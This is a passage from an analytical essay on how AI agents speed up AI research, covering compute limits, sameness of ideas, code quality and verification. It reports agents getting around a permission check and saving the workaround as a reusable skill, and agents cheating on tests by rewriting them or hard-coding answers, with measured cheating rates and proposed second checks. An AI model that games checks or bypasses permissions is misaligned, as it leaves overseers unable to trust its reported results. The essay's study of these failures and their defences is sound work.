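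If the two researchers worked forty-hour weeks, they spent about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The agents achieved about four times as much in ten times the hours, so they recovered less of the gap per hour. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close, but it suggests that they did better mainly by running more trials. The best method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen both the problem and how to score it.

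### Keeping lessons and paying for repairs

Agents may also help a laboratory keep a larger share of its gains. An engineer who finds out why a training job crashed may tell a few colleagues, but an agent can record the cause in a shared file for every agent that later works on the code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase. In a retrospective test, the company found that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they reached users.

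Shared notes can spread mistakes just as widely. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that get around a permission check to finish a task. One keeps no record, while the other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high score for the task and uses the skill again. A model later trained on the second agent's work may learn the same habit, and deleting the saved skill would then not remove it.

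Agents are better suited than people to repairs whose benefits take a long time to appear. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without agents the company would probably have left the errors unfixed. Genewein and colleagues mention a larger job, in which AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line software project, into another programming language in under two weeks.

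Agents could also separate tangled parts of a codebase, as Mozilla's engineers once did by hand. Even a team under pressure for quick results might then make these changes, if someone recognises which dependencies are the bottleneck.

### Knowing which result to trust

It is less certain that agents make each trial more likely to help. To choose good experiments, they need what Anthropic calls research taste, which includes deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

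Anthropic tested a small part of this with 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, then judged whether the researcher's choice or the model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

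With 129 cases, chance typically shifts each percentage by about four points, so the rise is probably real. The percentages themselves are harder to interpret because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. A model could beat those choices and still do worse than the same researcher on an ordinary day. The judge might also favour the reasoning of a model similar to itself.

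Vague goals make research results harder to check. People can time training code to see whether it runs faster, but judging whether a new training method makes a model more honest is partly a matter of interpretation. An agent may run a hundred experiments on honesty in a day and still leave people unsure what any of them means. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as quickly as agents write it, and the same could happen with experimental results.

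Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while major ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart. Agents could therefore speed up most of the work even if they never develop good research taste. Laboratories do make many small improvements, but Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the long-run efficiency gain to two large changes, one of which was the transformer. If their estimate is right, agents that are good only at small improvements could speed up progress for years without finding the large changes that produce most of the gain.

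### Does computing limit the speed-up?

Testing ideas for training recipes also takes computing power, because it requires training a model. Participants in the debate over METR's estimate disagree about how much of the speed-up to attribute to AI and how much to the computing power used in these experiments.

Cotra starts from the fact that better software is only one source of progress. Effective computing is the amount of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply the whole increase in pace. Let *s* be software's earlier share of progress on a logarithmic scale. To double the overall pace, software progress must become

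1 + 1/*s*

times as fast. If software used to supply half of all progress, it must now improve three times as fast, and if it supplied two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, with 2 to 3 as a cautious range.

Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' labour and the computing available for experiments. A model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, combines them as

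software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experimental computing)^0.45.

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labour and experimental computing doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. The table shows how much AI would have to multiply researchers' labour if experimental computing stayed on its usual path, and if the laboratory increased computing by the same factor as labour.

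| Speed-up in software progress | Labour needed, computing unchanged | Labour needed, computing raised equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.5× | 2× |
| 2.5× | 5.3× | 2.5× |
| 3× | 7.4× | 3× |

Cotra uses equal exponents and estimates that labour must be multiplied by about 4 to 9 when the acceleration begins. Sustaining the acceleration requires a larger multiple, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner while the number of people grows no faster than before. Cotra therefore suggests that AI may now be multiplying labour at Anthropic by about ten, with wide uncertainty. This is consistent with informal estimates of about twelve from the company's staff.

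In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks the last column is closer to what happened. If AI makes researchers more productive, each unit of experimental computing becomes more useful, so a sensible company will buy more of it or move some from other work. When labour and computing grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting gain and computing for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44 percentage points to AI itself and 36 to computing.

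METR's statement about training compute does not settle the matter, because experiments use separate runs. Some staff remarks in METR's assessment suggest that experiments have multiplied. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, quotes one researcher who says that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another who is now held up only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

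The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that each additional unit of computing costs the same. To get more, Anthropic has to buy chips or take them from training and paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company will have added less experimental computing, and AI deserves more of the credit. According to the same summary, AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. AI would also deserve more credit if Anthropic had been slow to move its chips, but Tadepalli finds that hard to believe after a full year.

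Part of the disagreement is about what to credit to AI. If Anthropic bought the extra computing only because agents could use it, METR could reasonably credit the effects of that computing to AI. The distinction still matters for policy, because a limit on experimental computing would slow progress more if Tadepalli is right than if AI's labour produces nearly all the progress. Anthropic's records of how it divides its chips could largely settle the question, but it has not published them.

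Computing may limit future acceleration. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. In Greenblatt's formula, more labour always speeds up software progress, even with computing unchanged. Ten times as much labour speeds it up 3.5-fold, and a hundred times as much speeds it up 12.6-fold. In practice, computing may be a stricter limit than the formula implies. If a laboratory has enough computing for a thousand test runs a week, ten thousand proposals help only to the extent that someone can tell which thousand to test.

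On either side's figures, evolvability may have fallen even as progress sped up. If experiments increased tenfold while software progress tripled, the average experiment now contributes less than a third as much as before. Some decline would have occurred under human researchers too, because easy ideas run out. Working out how much of the decline comes from agents testing weaker or more repetitive ideas would require a count of experiments.

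### Many proposals, few ideas

Language models give similar answers to open questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and compared the answers of many models. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Most of the metaphors fell into two clusters, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. On a measure of similarity in meaning, answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Using models from several companies may therefore add less variety than one would expect.

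An invented example shows how a lack of variety could limit a laboratory's research. Suppose there are 1,000 possible research directions, and people make 100 proposals, each for a direction chosen at random. They will cover about 95 directions. Agents make 1,000 proposals, but 900 of these go to the same 20 familiar directions and only 100 are spread at random over the rest. The agents will cover about 115 directions, only a fifth more than people did with a tenth as many proposals.

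Science as a whole shows a similar but much weaker pattern. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics and led to 22% less engagement between scientists.

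The narrowing probably has a different cause from the one in *Artificial Hivemind*. Most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning, which work best where there is plenty of data and don't propose topics. Scientists may have moved to the areas with more data. This could happen in AI research too, where agents do best on problems with a quick, clear score. A laboratory might then neglect questions that are vague or slow to answer, even if its agents had plenty of ideas.

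Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In the 2026 experiment by Gurkan and colleagues, language models that rewrote small programs hundreds of times kept returning to structures they had already produced. But neither that experiment nor the metaphors involved frontier research. Anthropic's published figures measure lines of code and successful tasks, not distinct ideas.

Developers can also create variety deliberately by giving agents different starting points, rewarding them for trying something no earlier agent has tried, or keeping an archive of unfashionable results. The Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress without its archive. Agents also make unlikely ideas easier to test, so a laboratory could set aside a tenth of its runs for proposals its researchers consider unpromising. Human-run research lacks variety too, partly because researchers read the same papers.

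All these measures slow progress in the short run, because unusual ideas fail more often. A laboratory racing its competitors may be tempted to run the thousand safest proposals instead.

### Code that becomes harder to change

AI tools can speed up programming now and slow it down later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It compared how each group changed over time, so that lasting differences between the groups would not distort the result.

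In the first month after adoption, the projects added several times as much code as expected, but this advantage disappeared after about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both increases lasted. He, Miller and colleagues found that the added complexity and warnings later slowed development. The early changes brought quick gains but made later gains harder, as the first beneficial mutation did for the losing bacteria in the experiment by Woods and colleagues.

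The agents of late 2026 are much stronger than the tools in that study. Anthropic reports that over the past year its employees have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often. By the company's count, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. Many employees, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but is now about as good.

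This evidence is less independent than the evidence from the open-source projects. A Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and the comparison of code quality is based on opinion. A session can also succeed at the time but produce code that causes problems months later.

A system can get worse even if the quality per line stays the same. Suppose that people and agents both make one serious mistake in every thousand lines. A team that increases its output from a thousand lines a week to eight thousand will then make eight serious mistakes a week instead of one. An automated reviewer that catches a third of them still misses more than five. Each new line may also depend on others, so a codebase can become harder to change even if each part looks fine.

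Agents can reduce this complexity if someone asks them to. After a month of adding features, a team could have them spend a week deleting duplicate code and restoring the boundaries between modules. People rarely find time for this work, but agents can work on it overnight. This would reverse the pattern in the Cursor study only if agents cleaned up code as fast as they added it, which tests of current features would not measure.

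Formal verification offers stronger protection against some errors. A programmer states exactly what the code must do, and a proof checker confirms that it does so for every possible input. Writing such proofs used to take experts so long that few projects attempted it, but AI can now write long machine-checkable proofs, including proofs of several of the mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues list. An agent can reorganise a verified component freely, as long as the checker accepts a new proof that the component still meets its specification.

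The method works for components such as file systems and schedulers, whose jobs people can define precisely. It cannot show that a new data filter will produce a better model, because nobody can specify in advance everything "better" should mean. For such changes, a laboratory still has to run the experiment and trust its evaluator.

### When agents cheat on the test

An agent can pass a test without doing the task by rewriting the test or hard-coding the expected answers. Such fraud is fairly rare among human researchers and may end a career. Agents vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a security company, tested them in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

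Even a low rate of cheating matters when few of an agent's proposals are good. Suppose that 5% of its changes help and that all of these pass the test. The other 95% should fail, but the agent gets some of them through by cheating.

The table assumes that each agent gets unhelpful changes accepted at the cheating rate Gray Swan measured. The last column also assumes that a second, independent check catches nine out of ten cheats.

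| Agent | Rate of cheating | Accepted changes that really help | With a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 56% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 40% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 9% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 8% | 46% |

These percentages illustrate the mechanism but do not predict what happens in a real laboratory, because an agent may cheat more or less often in ordinary work than in Gray Swan's scenarios, and many attempts would fail. But they show why more trials do not make up for a weak test. An agent with a 4.1% rate that proposes ten times as many changes produces ten times as many real improvements and ten times as many false ones, and later work may build on each false one.

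Selection can then make the cheating more common, as it did with deception in Harris's model. Gong and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the evaluator stays the same. A fixed test that rewards finished tasks but doesn't penalise broken permissions will keep favouring agents that break them. They also cite evidence that models that learn to exploit their rewards in training can start to misbehave in other ways.

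The most useful protection is a second check that the agent cannot see or edit and that was not used in the original selection. Gong and colleagues recommend making safety rules a condition of acceptance, so that a high score cannot compensate for breaking them. Laboratories can also keep some tests secret, reproduce important results from a clean copy of the code, and have people read a random sample of accepted changes in full.

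A second checker helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two checkers each miss 10% of cheats, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, reviews the changes and judges whether sessions succeeded, so as a reviewer it may well miss some of the problems it missed as the author. A model from another company would be a more independent reviewer, although the similar answers in *Artificial Hivemind* suggest that it would not be fully independent.
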